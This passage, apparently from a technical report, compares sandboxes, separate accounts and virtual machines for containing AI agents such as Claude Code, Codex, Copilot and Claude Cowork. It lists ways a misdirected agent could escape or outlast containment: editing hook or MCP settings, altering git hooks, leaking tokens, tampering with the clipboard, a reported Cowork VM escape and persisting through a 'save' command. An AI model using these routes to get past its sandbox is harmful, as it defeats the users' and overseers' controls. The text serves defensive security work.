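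Wrapping the whole agent requires more permissions than wrapping a test command. Claude Code has to contact the model provider and save its own settings and history, so Ines has to allow both. Anthropic warns that a misdirected agent could use the second permission to add a hook or an MCP server to those settings, which would run without limits the next time Ines started Claude Code outside the runtime. She can prevent this by blocking changes to the files that Claude Code loads its configuration from. The runtime already blocks changes to some of these files inside the project folder.

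It also handles errors more cautiously than the built-in sandbox. If its settings file is empty or invalid, it does not start. If the file is missing, it starts with the network blocked and almost nothing writable. Ines would probably notice either problem quickly, because the agent could not do its work.

### How the defaults of Codex and Copilot compare

Codex and GitHub Copilot restrict the agent's processes differently, and neither is stricter in every respect. The table gives their defaults for local use, with Claude Code for comparison. It is based mainly on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* and *Configuring local sandbox settings*.

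| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot command-line tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | No | Yes | No, unless an employer requires it |
| Files that commands can change | Project and a temporary folder | Project and temporary folders | Current folder, temporary folders, git's data and some caches |
| Files that commands can read | Most of the computer | Most of the computer | The repository and selected system and tool folders |
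| Internet access | Asks about each new site | Off | On |
| Local MCP servers inside the sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| When the sandbox blocks a command | May ask to retry outside | May ask to retry outside | May ask to retry outside |
| When the system cannot enforce the policy | Runs without the sandbox | Refuses | Refuses |

Codex has the best default settings, because its sandbox is already on. The sandbox depends heavily on blocking the network, since commands inside it can read most of the disk. If Ines approves internet access for a command that installs a library, that command could read her cloud credentials and send them out. Even without internet access, anything a command prints goes to the model provider.

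Copilot has tighter limits on reading, which would normally prevent commands from reading Ines's SSH key. But it gives commands internet access and lets them read the configuration of developer tools, including login tokens for package registries. Under the default settings, a misdirected command could therefore steal one of those tokens. Users can turn off this access or limit which sites commands may contact, although some installations will then fail.

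The products also treat git's own data differently. Codex makes it read-only, along with the folders that hold agents' instructions and settings. Copilot leaves it writable so that the agent can commit its changes. But the data includes git hooks, so an agent could alter a hook that would then run with Ines's full access the next time she used git.

When GitHub released a preview in June 2026, Copilot's local sandbox covered only shell commands. It now also covers MCP servers and language servers by default. The Copilot desktop app has its own settings, which by default allow access to the local network as well as the internet, so someone who uses both programs needs to check the settings in each.

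### One policy for several systems

Copilot's local sandbox uses Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software kit that applies one access policy through several kinds of sandbox. Microsoft (2026) introduced MXC at its Build conference as a way for developers to contain agents on Windows, but it also works on macOS and Linux.

A developer writes the policy as JSON. One of Microsoft's example policies lets a Python command read the folders that contain programming tools and write to temporary folders, but blocks outgoing connections and stops the command after 30 seconds. MXC translates the policy into bubblewrap settings on Linux, a Seatbelt profile on macOS, or an AppContainer-based sandbox on Windows. It can also use virtual machines or a separate Windows account.

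On Windows, the same policy may take effect in different ways, because not every version has the same features. Holmwood read the source code in June 2026 and found three methods, which MXC tries in this order:

| Method | When MXC can use it | How it controls files |
|---|---|---|
| BaseContainer | The Windows version has a new function for starting sandboxed programs | Windows receives the whole policy and applies it |
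| AppContainer with a file broker | Windows has the broker, and the developer built MXC with support for it | A Windows service decides on each file request |
| AppContainer with edited permissions | Neither of the above is available | MXC changes the permissions on the user's real files, then changes them back |

The standard build left out support for the file broker, so MXC used either BaseContainer or edited permissions. Editing permissions is the clumsiest method, and if the program crashes halfway through, the sandbox's identity may be left with access to Ines's files. Holmwood found that MXC records each change so it can remove leftover permissions the next time it starts. GitHub avoids the problem by requiring Windows versions that support BaseContainer.

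With either AppContainer method, MXC starts the command with a fresh set of environment variables, so the command does not inherit any keys stored in Ines's. MXC can also block the command's access to the clipboard and to the part of the Windows kernel that handles graphics, which contains a good deal of code that an attacker might exploit.

These features do not guarantee that the sandbox will contain the agent. In its June preview, Microsoft warned that some generated policies were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". At that time, MXC on Windows could not yet deny access to a particular folder or filter connections by website.

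Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October 2026 and released version 1.0 the next day, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a detailed set of personal notes on the project. MXC can now deny access to particular folders on Windows, and programs that ignore the network proxy can no longer reach the internet on Linux and macOS. But according to the notes, no sandbox changed when Microsoft removed the warning, and MXC's virtual machine options remained experimental. The notes still recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker.

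That seems a sensible reading for now. A first stable release mainly means that the programming interface will stop changing, and deleting a warning doesn't amount to a promise that the sandbox will withstand an attack. Copilot's users have another reason for caution, because they depend on MXC even if they haven't heard of it.

Operating systems also differ in how strongly they can enforce a common policy. In a discussion of MXC on the forum Hacker News, the programmer Simon Willison gave the example of macOS, where MXC cannot restrict commands to particular websites without a separate proxy. A policy tested only on Linux may therefore provide less protection, or cause an error, on a Mac.

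MXC can help developers write narrow policies. In audit mode, it records which files and other resources a program uses, then produces a policy that allows only those. The sandbox is off during the recording, so audit mode is suitable only for programs the developer already trusts.

### Sandlock: deciding while the command runs

The policies described so far are mostly fixed before a command starts, which is awkward when one command has several phases. For example, a command may install a library and then run tests. The installation needs internet access but the tests may not, and a fixed policy has to allow it for both or neither.

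Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, a Linux sandbox for code that agents run. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a program may read, directly through Landlock and seccomp. A supervisor, which is a separate program outside the sandbox, makes decisions that depend on what the sandboxed program is doing. When that program makes a system call that requires such a decision, the kernel pauses it and passes the decision to the supervisor. For example, the supervisor could detect that tests are starting and block internet access from then on.

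A program can change its request between the check and the action. For example, it might ask to connect to an approved address, wait for the supervisor to check it, and replace the address before the kernel reads it again. Sandlock prevents this by copying the address, checking the copy, and using that copy to make the connection itself. When a program wants to start another program, Sandlock first freezes every process that could alter the request, and refuses the request if it cannot freeze them.

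The supervisor uses program names only as a hint that a new phase has begun, and then tightens the limits on the agent. It relies on these limits for protection rather than on recognizing dangerous programs by name, because an agent could rename a program.

Two other Sandlock features would be useful to Ines. It can hold back a command's file changes until she has seen them, then apply or discard them, which would help with an agent that deletes too much. It can also divide a task into stages with different access. For example, one stage might read the customer database without network access, and another might use the network without being able to open the database. The second stage still receives whatever the first passes on, so somebody has to design the division carefully.

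Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's restrictions with ten fixed checks. They tried reading, writing and connecting both inside and outside the permitted range, opening a private folder from a stage with access and from one without, and exceeding limits on memory and the number of processes. Sandlock gave the intended result in all ten. These checks confirm that the rules take effect, but they don't test whether Sandlock would withstand a skilled attempt to break out.

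The speed measurements, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, are more informative:

- **Starting a command.** Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, for a total of about 6. The same command took about 44 times as long in a new Docker container.
- **Running a database.** Redis, a fast database, handled about 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker it reached about 76% of the speed without a sandbox.
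- **Network messages that the supervisor checks.** A short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. This is a large relative increase, but a call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

Startup time adds up because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each one would add about eight seconds of waiting, while Sandlock would add about a fifth of a second. People can avoid most of Docker's delay by keeping one container open for many commands, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Docker.

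Sandlock will not run on Linux versions older than 6.12, so that nobody unknowingly gets weaker protection. Python, Node and two other common tools worked unmodified under Sandlock once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng have not yet tested a wider range of tools.

### The shared kernel

The main objection to these sandboxes is that, like containers, they depend on the host's kernel having no exploitable flaw. Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from Sandlock's threat model and recommend a microVM for running hostile code from several parties on one machine.

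This matters more on a shared workstation because the kernel that confines Ines's agent also keeps her programs out of Karl's files. A successful attack on the kernel could expose his payroll records even if he had set every permission correctly. Seccomp lowers the risk by blocking system calls that the command doesn't need, but a test program needs many of them.

Proponents usually reply that process sandboxes are fast, work with the tools already on the machine, and let the user open one folder or block one file without building a separate environment. These advantages also affect security, because people may stop using a sandbox that gets in their way. Some of Prasakis's respondents complained about recreating their tools and sharing files, problems that a process sandbox largely avoids.

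The reply is persuasive for Ines's present work. Even if the kernel had no flaws, an agent could reach her credentials through a readable home folder, an MCP server outside the sandbox or a retry that an old rule approves, and she can fix all three in an afternoon. The reply is much less persuasive for someone who runs unknown code all day, because changing settings can't repair an undiscovered kernel flaw.

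She could also use both kinds of boundary by running Claude Code's built-in sandbox inside a virtual machine, where it can limit individual commands. Inside an ordinary container, bubblewrap often cannot create the namespaces it needs. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for this case, which Anthropic recommends only when something else already provides isolation.

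## Giving the agent its own account and desktop session

A process sandbox starts with Ines's access and removes parts of it, so the agent can still reach anything that nobody thought to block. If the agent runs under its own account instead, it starts without access to Ines's private files, and somebody has to share each folder it needs.

A separate account mainly separates files and stored secrets. The clipboard, screen and keyboard belong to a desktop session, which Windows creates when a person logs in. Session isolation means running the agent in its own login session, away from the person's desktop. A separate account often comes with a separate session, but not always. If Ines uses the Windows option to run a program as a different user, the program runs under that user's account but normally appears on her desktop, where it can read whatever she copies.

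### What changes with the account

Windows identifies each account by a security identifier (SID), a unique value that stays the same even if someone renames the account. Windows checks this value against a file's permissions, so an agent with its own SID can't open a file that only Ines may open.

Holmwood lists what a different SID denies the agent by default:

- the person's profile, which includes the home folder and so Ines's SSH key and cloud credentials file
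- the person's section of the registry, the Windows settings database, where some programs store saved logins
- secrets that Windows has encrypted for that person
- the person's logon token, which lets programs use shared network folders and other services without asking for a password again

The third item protects Ines even if one of her files leaks. Windows' built-in Data Protection API encrypts secrets with keys tied to a person's login, and browsers use it to protect saved passwords and cookies. Any program running as Ines can have Windows decrypt them, usually without her noticing, but a program running under another account can't, so a copy of the encrypted file is of little use to it.

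A separate account also keeps the agent from using any administrator rights that Ines has. In Microsoft's design, agents get standard accounts, which can't change the system or open other people's private files. A misdirected agent running under her account could request administrator rights through a prompt that she might approve out of habit.

Linux and macOS work on the same principle, with a numeric user ID in place of the SID. On macOS, each account also has its own login keychain. Default file permissions vary more. Ubuntu, for example, made new home folders private only in 2021, so on an older installation another account may be able to read much of Ines's home folder. Her SSH key is probably safe, because the usual SSH program won't use a private key that other accounts can read.

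The drawback is that Ines and her agent now have to share files between two accounts. She has to give the agent's account permission to change the repository, and she may need permission to change the files it creates. Since 2022, Git also hasn't worked in a repository that belongs to another account unless the user makes an exception.

People may be tempted to solve such problems by sharing too much. For example, Codex's separate accounts on Windows can still read Ines's SSH key because the setup program shares her folder with them.

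### Windows agent workspace

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent workspace, which gives each agent its own account and desktop session. It is meant for agents such as Copilot Actions, which looks at the screen and clicks, types and scrolls in ordinary apps. The person can keep working on their own desktop while the agent runs, and can watch it, approve sensitive steps or take over. According to Microsoft, agent workspace is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine.

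An agent in the workspace can request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to these folders when they needed it, and users could prevent this only by turning the whole feature off. Preview builds from 26100.7344 onwards ask for consent by default, and each agent has a settings page with three choices: always allow, ask every time, or never allow.

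The choice covers the six folders as a group. This suits Ines fairly well, because her SSH key and cloud credentials are normally in hidden folders elsewhere in her profile. It suits Karl much less, because letting an agent sort the invoices in his Documents folder also gives it access to his Downloads and Desktop folders and any payroll records he keeps in Documents. The agent can read, change or delete all of these files.

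Karl could give the agent narrower access by refusing it the six folders and sharing one folder that contains copies of the invoices. Microsoft explains that people can share files with an agent's account the same way they do with family or coworkers.

Two other defaults affect what the agent can use:

- **Apps.** The agent can run any app that somebody installed for all users. To limit this, people can install apps for particular users or specifically for agents.
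- **MCP servers.** Developers can register these with Windows, which calls them agent connectors. In the newer preview builds, registered connectors run inside the workspace by default. This closes a gap that the process sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex leave open, though only for servers that somebody has registered.

In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) called agent workspace a private preview. Its support page, updated that December, described the feature as experimental and off by default. MXC, which had its general release in October 2026, is a separate kit for developers and doesn't turn on agent workspace. Before relying on the workspace, an office should check which Windows versions include it and whether Microsoft supports it on those versions.

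Although agent workspace is in preview, Microsoft has said that it rests on recognized security boundaries, to which the company will apply its usual criteria for fixing vulnerabilities. Microsoft made no such commitment for the June preview of MXC.

### The life of an MXC session

MXC offers session isolation to developers who want to put their own agents, or parts of them, under a separate account. Holmwood read the code for this option, called Isolation Session, in June 2026. A complete run has six steps:

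1. The agent's software registers with the Windows service that manages these sessions.
2. Windows creates a new user account for the agent and chooses its name.
3. MXC asks Windows to share the folders named in the policy with the new account.
4. Windows starts a session for that account.
5. Windows runs the command in the session, and MXC passes its input and output across the boundary.
6. MXC stops the session and removes the account.

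The software can repeat step 5 for several commands before it stops the session. In June, this was the only MXC sandbox that could stay open between commands, while the others repeated their whole set-up for each one. An open session saves time, but whatever one task leaves behind may still be there for the next, so Ines would do better with a new account for unrelated work.

MXC does not cancel the registration from step 1. All of a program's current sandboxes share it, so cancelling it for one would shut down the others.

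Step 3 needs the most care. When Windows shares a folder with the agent, the permission covers everything inside it. If a developer asked for the whole C: drive or the folder containing all user profiles, the agent could gain access to far more than the task required. On the shop's computer, that might include both Ines's and Karl's files.

MXC therefore has an emergency filter that drops requests for certain top-level folders: every drive letter, the Windows folder, the main program folders and the folder that holds the user profiles. Its developers acknowledge that it can miss a folder requested under another name, because it compares names as text. They describe the filter as temporary and say the proper fix belongs in Windows.

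The filter doesn't cover an individual profile, so a carelessly written policy could still share Ines's entire home folder and restore most of the access that the separate account removed. Environment variables can also bypass the separation, because the program that starts the command supplies them. If it passes on a variable containing a cloud key, the agent receives the key regardless of its SID.

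It is also unclear what privileges the new account has. MXC leaves these to Windows, and the component responsible had not been released when Holmwood wrote. The account might be an ordinary one that can open anything available to all users, or it might have tighter limits. Until Microsoft documents this, people who share a machine should assume the account is an ordinary one.

In June, session isolation required a test version of Windows, and Microsoft listed it as experimental. MXC became generally available in October, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, but it is less clear whether session isolation is still experimental. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) labels two kinds of small virtual machine as experimental but not the isolated session. In CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), the label might apply to sessions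 too or only to virtual machines. A developer should check the installed version rather than assume that the general release made session isolation stable.

### Several people on one machine

Only an administrator can turn on agent workspace, and doing so turns it on for every user of the computer, including other administrators. If Ines administers the shop's workstation and turns the feature on to try Copilot Actions, it also becomes available to Karl.

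This does not give Ines's agent access to Karl's Documents folder, because the six folders belong to the person the agent works for. Newer builds also ask for consent before sharing them. But Karl may see requests from agents he never expected to use. Ines should tell him before she turns the feature on, and he should know where the setting that refuses access is.

The folder that Karl once made readable to everyone is a bigger problem. An agent account can open any folder that is open to all authenticated users, which includes everyone with an account on the machine. Ines's agent could read his forgotten folder from its separate account, just as it could from hers. No consent prompt would appear, because the folder isn't one of the six and its permissions already allow access.

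Karl has to fix this himself by limiting the folder to the people who need it. Ines can do the same for her own files. Both should also check the public profile, a set of folders that Windows shares among all users, because people use it to exchange a file quickly and then forget to delete the copy.

A separate account also makes some kinds of sharing safer. If Karl had shared his folder with Ines alone, an agent running as Ines could open it, but an agent with its own SID could not. An agent with its own account doesn't inherit the access that colleagues have given each other, which is usually what those colleagues would want.

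One of Microsoft's stated design goals is that nobody other than an agent's owner, not even an administrator, should have special access to the agent. But Windows administrators can ordinarily take control of any file on the machine, so Karl should assume that Ines could read whatever his agent stores there.

Some side effects are only inconvenient. In the preview, the PC does not sleep while Copilot has an active conversation. Anyone who tries to shut it down may see a warning that someone else is still using it, even when no other person is. On some company PCs, Windows also left behind profiles for agent accounts after the conversation ended. Microsoft was working on a fix.

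Companies may want to set the rules centrally instead of leaving them to each user. Microsoft said in June that employers would be able to require MXC isolation through Intune, its service for managing company computers. In October, the policies it planned to release soon were for process containers, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*.

### The clipboard as a path in both directions

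The clipboard works much like a shared file that most programs on a desktop can read and overwrite, though people tend to think of it as holding one piece of text for a few seconds.

Reading the clipboard is the more obvious risk. Ines copies a database password from her password manager and pastes it into a settings page. If the agent shares her desktop, it can read the password from the clipboard before she pastes it, without accessing the password manager or its files. Clipboard managers keep older items, so the password may remain available long after she has copied something else.

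Writing to the clipboard causes a different kind of harm. Suppose that Karl copies a supplier's bank account number from an invoice. A misdirected agent that has never had access to the bank replaces it with another number before he pastes it into the bank's payment form. He sees a number of the right length in the right field and may well approve the payment.

Ines faces a similar danger in her terminal. If the agent puts a command on the clipboard, perhaps at her request, and she pastes and runs it, the command runs outside the sandbox with her full authority, and the agent's own limits don't apply.

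A program that can capture the screen can read an open email, and one that can send artificial keystrokes can type into Ines's unrestricted terminal. A program on her desktop can also show a fake login window. Microsoft says its session isolation reduces the threats of fake windows, artificial input and data leaks between sessions.

On Windows, each session has its own clipboard and desktop, so an agent in a separate session can copy and paste between its own apps without affecting Ines. This protection ends if something reconnects the sessions, such as a remote desktop connection that synchronizes their clipboards.

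### Separate limits within one session

Some agents have to stay in the person's session. MXC's process sandbox for Windows can still restrict their use of the desktop through a job object, a Windows feature that applies limits to a group of processes.

Holmwood found ten such limits in the code. Separate limits block reading the clipboard, writing to it and injecting input. Others stop a process from using windows that belong to programs outside the group, switching desktops, changing display settings or logging the user off. MXC's default policy blocks clipboard access and injected input.

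Controlling clipboard reading and writing separately is useful because the risks differ. An agent with only write permission could translate a letter and put the result on the clipboard without seeing what was there before. Karl should still read the letter before he sends it. An agent with only read permission could work on text that he copies, but it would also see everything else he copied while it was running. Ines's coding agent needs neither permission.

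The limit on artificial input is newer than most of the others, and some older versions of Windows don't support it. MXC leaves it out on those versions because Windows would otherwise reject the whole set of limits. The same policy can therefore give weaker protection on a PC running an older version. MXC's developers wrote a small test program that runs inside the sandbox and checks that each forbidden operation fails.

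None of the ten limits specifically covers screenshots. If the agent needs no windows, MXC can block its access to the part of the Windows kernel that handles graphics, which should also prevent ordinary screen capture. An agent that does need windows is better run in a separate session.

On macOS, MXC uses Seatbelt for the same purpose. The Seatbelt profile can deny access to the clipboard service, the window-drawing service, and an interface to input devices. Blocking the clipboard service stops both reading and writing, so users can't block one without the other, as they can on Windows.

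### How other desktops compare

Without a sandbox, protection depends on the desktop. The table shows the usual behaviour. The Windows row assumes the agent has its own session.

| Desktop | Clipboard | Screen | Artificial input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, separate session | Each session has its own | The agent sees only its own desktop | Reaches only the agent's own windows |
| macOS, shared session | Most programs can read and change it | Needs the person's consent | Needs the person's consent |
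| Linux with X11 | Any connected program can read and change it | Any connected program can capture it | Any connected program can send it |
| Linux with Wayland | Normally only the active window's program can read it | Needs consent on the main desktops; some others allow it freely | No general method in the basic protocol, but extensions allow it |
| Qubes OS | Each virtual machine has its own | A virtual machine sees only its own windows | Reaches only the virtual machine's own windows |

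X11, the older of the two Linux systems, offers the least protection. It dates from the 1980s and treats all connected programs as trustworthy. A program that can draw a window can usually also record the keys that Ines types in another window. File rules don't prevent this, so a sandbox has to block the connection to X11 itself. A separate account helps because it can't connect to her desktop by default. She loses that protection if she opens the connection to all local users, which some people do to get a graphical program working.

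Under Wayland, the program that manages the windows controls these requests. It normally gives copied text only to the program in the active window, so an agent in the background can't keep watching the clipboard. Clipboard managers need an exception, which some desktops offer to any program that requests it. Older programs written for X11 can also run under Wayland through a compatibility layer, where they may still be able to monitor one another. Knowing that a desktop uses Wayland is therefore not enough to decide whether it is safe.

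macOS protects the screen and input better than the clipboard. Consent given to the terminal may still extend to the agent, and programs have traditionally been able to read the clipboard without asking. In 2025, Apple announced an alert for programs that read it when the person has not chosen to paste.

Qubes OS isolates programs more strictly by running groups of them in separate virtual machines and showing their windows together on one desktop. To move text between machines, the person copies it as usual, presses a second key combination to place it on a shared clipboard, switches windows, and uses two more combinations to paste it. An agent can't perform these steps for another virtual machine, so it receives only what the person deliberately sends.

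Qubes makes people transfer text between machines deliberately, using four key combinations instead of the usual two to copy and paste. The person still has to judge whether the text is safe, because pasting from the agent's machine into a trusted one can introduce a harmful command or exploit a flaw in the program that receives it.

### The convenience of a joined clipboard

Most people would not accept the Qubes procedure for everyday work. Prasakis chose a more convenient design for SideKernel, which runs agents in a small virtual machine on a Mac. Users can copy text in either direction between the Mac and Claude Code inside the sandbox. They can copy images only into the sandbox, for example when Ines wants to show the agent a screenshot of a broken page.

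The reason is usability. Sandbox users reported file sharing, in which Prasakis included the clipboard, as one of their main difficulties. Prasakis then tested whether SideKernel and four other working sandboxes could paste an image into Claude and copy text from Claude to the Mac. Only SideKernel had a built-in way to do either.

These tests check whether a feature exists, not whether it is safe, so a sandbox that deliberately kept the clipboards apart would fail both. Prasakis also lists the risks accepted for each design choice. The list covers the shared project folder, where the agent can destroy files, and automatic connections to services that the agent starts, but the entry for the clipboard is blank.

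That seems too generous, mainly because clipboard text can travel out of the sandbox to the Mac. An agent as hostile as SideKernel's threat model assumes could use that text to influence what the person does outside the sandbox. For example, Ines could paste a harmful command into her own terminal even if the virtual machine works perfectly.

How much of the user's clipboard the agent can see depends on when text moves into the agent's session. Prasakis describes the Mac's clipboard as something the user can paste into SideKernel. If text moves only when Ines pastes it, the agent doesn't see the password she copied for another app. Clipboards that stay synchronized would expose the password as soon as she copied it. Products may call both arrangements a shared clipboard, so users should find out which one they have.

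Letting images be copied in but not out closes one route out, but it does little about the larger problem because commands and account numbers are text. A user who wants to keep the convenience of copy and paste can let text in on request and read anything that comes out before using it. For Ines, that mostly means not pasting the agent's commands straight into a terminal, and for Karl it means checking an account number against the invoice after pasting it.

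### Agents that need a desktop and agents that need only a shell

The right kind of session depends on how the agent works. A coding agent mostly reads files and runs commands, so it can do without a visible desktop. It can usually check web pages in a browser that opens no window. An office agent such as Copilot Actions has to see and click buttons, so it needs a desktop.

Agent workspace is the closest match among Microsoft's documented designs for an agent that needs a desktop. It gives the agent its own desktop and lets the person watch or intervene. Its main limitation is that it is still in preview.

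The first release of MXC's session isolation supported only non-interactive sessions, with more to follow, although Microsoft presented the feature as suitable for long-running work and for agents that need a desktop for automation. It could run commands and background programs under a separate account, but it could not yet replace agent workspace for agents that had to operate ordinary apps.

| What the agent needs | Windows agent workspace | MXC session isolation |
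|---|---|---|
| A shell or background program | Can run registered MCP servers, but the design centres on apps | Supported |
| A visible desktop | Supported in preview | Not in the first release |
| Someone to watch and take over | Supported in preview | The calling program receives the output of commands |

Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup in which a coding agent directed by a person runs in the user's own session rather than a separate one, while its tools and commands can run in containers. This keeps the agent close to the developer's files and editor, but it also gives the harness the access of the developer's account unless the product isolates the harness too.

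Ines could reasonably keep her process sandbox for short tasks and block its clipboard access. If she leaves an agent running for hours, a separate account becomes more attractive because the agent can't reach new files in her profile, even if nobody has added them to a blocklist. She would have to share the repository with that account and set up the agent's tools once.

Karl's case is harder because his agent may need some of the access that the new account removes. The agent starts without his email or bank logins, so if he wants it to collect invoices from his mailbox, he has to give it access. Logging in through the agent's browser gives it all his messages, though the separate session still keeps it away from his clipboard and the bank page open on his own desktop. He could instead save the invoices to a folder himself and share only that folder, but then he would be doing part of the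 work.

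## Running the agent in a virtual machine

If Karl's agent runs under its own account, it still sends its system calls to the kernel that controls access to his payroll records. A virtual machine gives the agent a separate kernel, so the agent can crash or even take over the virtual machine's operating system without crashing or taking over the workstation's.

### How a hypervisor separates the guest from the host

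A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines, called guests, with help from features built into the processor. It gives each guest some of the computer's memory and processor time. The guest's kernel manages this share as if it were a whole computer, but the processor translates every memory address the guest uses through a table that only the hypervisor can change. The table does not include the host's own memory, so the guest cannot address it. The guest's disk is usually a large file on the host, and a program called the virtual machine monitor imitates the network card and other devices.

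Suppose Ines's agent runs the failing test in a virtual machine. When the test program opens a file, the guest's kernel handles the system call and looks on the guest's disk. Ines's SSH key isn't there, so she doesn't need a rule to stop the agent from reading it. The guest also has its own process table, the kernel's list of running programs, so the agent can't see or stop her browser or password manager. Even root access is limited to the guest, so Ines can let the agent install system packages, which she would not want it to do on the workstation.

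The hypervisor and the virtual machine monitor usually have a smaller attack surface than a full kernel. Prasakis notes that large cloud providers rely on the virtual machine boundary when they run untrusted code.

A virtual machine may still reveal details about its host. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) tested several sandboxes for such leaks. Two of the three microVMs leaked nothing in these tests, and the third leaked the host's processor details. The container tool gVisor leaked the host's total memory and product name. These leaks are small, and the paper attributes them to one setting and two unfinished features rather than to a deeper difference in isolation.

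### Channels between the guest and the host

An agent would be of little use to Ines if it couldn't exchange data with the host. Sandbox developers therefore add channels between the two, but the hypervisor does not check what passes through them.

- **Mounted folders.** Mounting makes a host folder appear inside the guest. Both sides use the same files, so if the agent deletes one, it disappears from Ines's disk too.
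- **Virtual sockets.** These connect a program in the guest directly to one on the host without using the network. They carry commands, terminal text and requests for files. The program on the host normally has the user's access, so its developer has to treat every message from the guest as possibly hostile.
- **Forwarded ports.** A port is a numbered connection point for a network service. If the agent starts a test copy of the shop's website in the guest, port forwarding lets Ines open it in her usual browser. It can also expose a malicious service to the host.
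- **The clipboard.** Some products join the guest's clipboard to the host's, which lets a harmful command out as ordinary text.

Most agents also need a network connection, at least to reach the model.

### Claude Cowork's two local designs

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine contained the agent loop, the part of the harness that exchanges messages with the model and carries out its tool calls. According to Anthropic, the virtual machine had access to the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder, but nothing else on the host. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain.

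Cowork's design had an advantage over Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which lets some commands run outside it after approval. Cowork had no program outside the virtual machine that could authorize such an exception. Cloud services often use a similar arrangement. *Tide* (2026) describes platforms that give each agent a microVM containing its harness, its files and the tools it starts.

The drawback of running the agent loop inside the virtual machine was that if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine.

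It also moved local MCP servers to the host, because they were harder to audit inside the guest and updates to the guest could break them. Some could not run in the guest because they had to work with programs on the host, such as databases.

| Part of the agent | First design | Later local design |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Guest | Host |
| Built-in file tools | Guest | Host |
| Local MCP servers | Guest, where possible | Host |
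| Shell commands and code that Claude writes | Guest | Guest |

### Whether the security cost was minimal

Anthropic says that moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections are available to code the agent runs. This is a reasonable defence for code execution, which stayed in the virtual machine. For example, if Claude writes a faulty script to rename Karl's invoices, the script still runs there.

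The claim is weaker for the tools that moved out of the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that when the virtual machine is unavailable, shell commands stop but the file and web tools keep working. Anthropic wanted this reliability, but the hypervisor no longer confines those tools, so the application's own permission checks have to keep them within the folders the user connected. A mistake in those checks could expose anything Karl can open, whereas in the first design it could expose only what the guest could reach.

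Local MCP servers have even fewer limits. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* states that these servers and hook commands run outside the virtual machine, under the user's own account. Anthropic compares the servers to any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. The servers have the same kind of access as that software, but unlike most of it, they can take instructions from a model that has just read a stranger's document.

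Some of Cowork's most powerful features also work outside the virtual machine. One is computer use, which lets Claude see the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard, according to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*. The company's *Claude Cowork security* adds that the Chrome integration uses the person's real browser, with its cookies and active logins. If Karl is logged in to the bank, the virtual machine does not separate the agent from that session.

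In July 2026, the security firm Accomplish AI reported that Cowork's local version on Macs shared the host's file system with the guest and relied on permissions inside the guest to hide most of it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, an agent that gained root access in the guest through a Linux flaw could read the user's SSH keys and cloud credentials. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports that Linux developers fixed the flaw in June but Anthropic released no specific patch for Cowork. Accomplish AI recommended sharing less of the file system and protecting the connection more strictly.

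Moving the agent loop did not cause the failure, but the failure undermines Anthropic's reason for calling the downside minimal. The virtual machine can limit code to the right files only if something outside the guest enforces that limit. Anthropic counted six isolation mechanisms in its account of the first design, but only two were enforced outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an agent gained root access.

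"Minimal" may be accurate for someone who uses no local MCP servers and mainly asks Claude to run scripts. For a user with several MCP servers and a connected browser, the hypervisor confines only a modest part of what the agent can do.

### SideKernel's parts and how it starts

SideKernel, Prasakis's sandbox for Macs, keeps the whole of Claude Code in the guest. On the host it has a virtual machine monitor, which uses Apple's Virtualization framework, and a small credential proxy. The guest has a stripped-down Linux kernel, the Ubuntu operating system and a small control program. If Ines had a Mac, starting it would go roughly like this:

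1. She opens her project folder in the terminal and types a short command.
2. The virtual machine monitor prepares a new microVM and copies in the skills, plugins and helper agents she has set up for Claude Code.
3. The Linux kernel boots and starts the control program as the guest's first process.
4. The control program mounts the project folder and connects to the host through a virtual socket.
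5. Ines gets a terminal inside the guest, where Claude Code is already installed. A different command in step 1 starts Claude directly.

The first time, macOS also asks for her password before SideKernel can use her existing Claude login.

If Claude later needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, it can request the file by running a command in the guest, and Ines has to approve the request on the host. The control program also watches for new network services and makes their ports available on the Mac without asking for approval, a risk that Prasakis accepts.

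Each microVM is temporary, but Ines can type "save" in the guest to keep installed packages and settings for later sandboxes. This addresses the survey complaint about repeated set-up. However, the command runs inside the guest, which Prasakis's threat model assumes the agent fully controls. Unless something on the host checks the request, a hostile agent could presumably save its own changes and persist into Ines's next project.

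SideKernel fixes the hashes of its kernel and operating system files in advance so it can detect altered copies. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* records that several earlier Mac versions of Cowork did not verify the contents of the guest's disk image before starting it, so a program already running under the user's account could alter the guest and gain access to mounted folders.

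Virtual machines generally do a poor job of protecting a guest from its host. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected a finding about Cowork's Windows version because an attacker would already need to be running code on the host. This limit is normal for such a product, but it matters more when third-party MCP servers also run on the host.

### Five sandboxes and 23 tests

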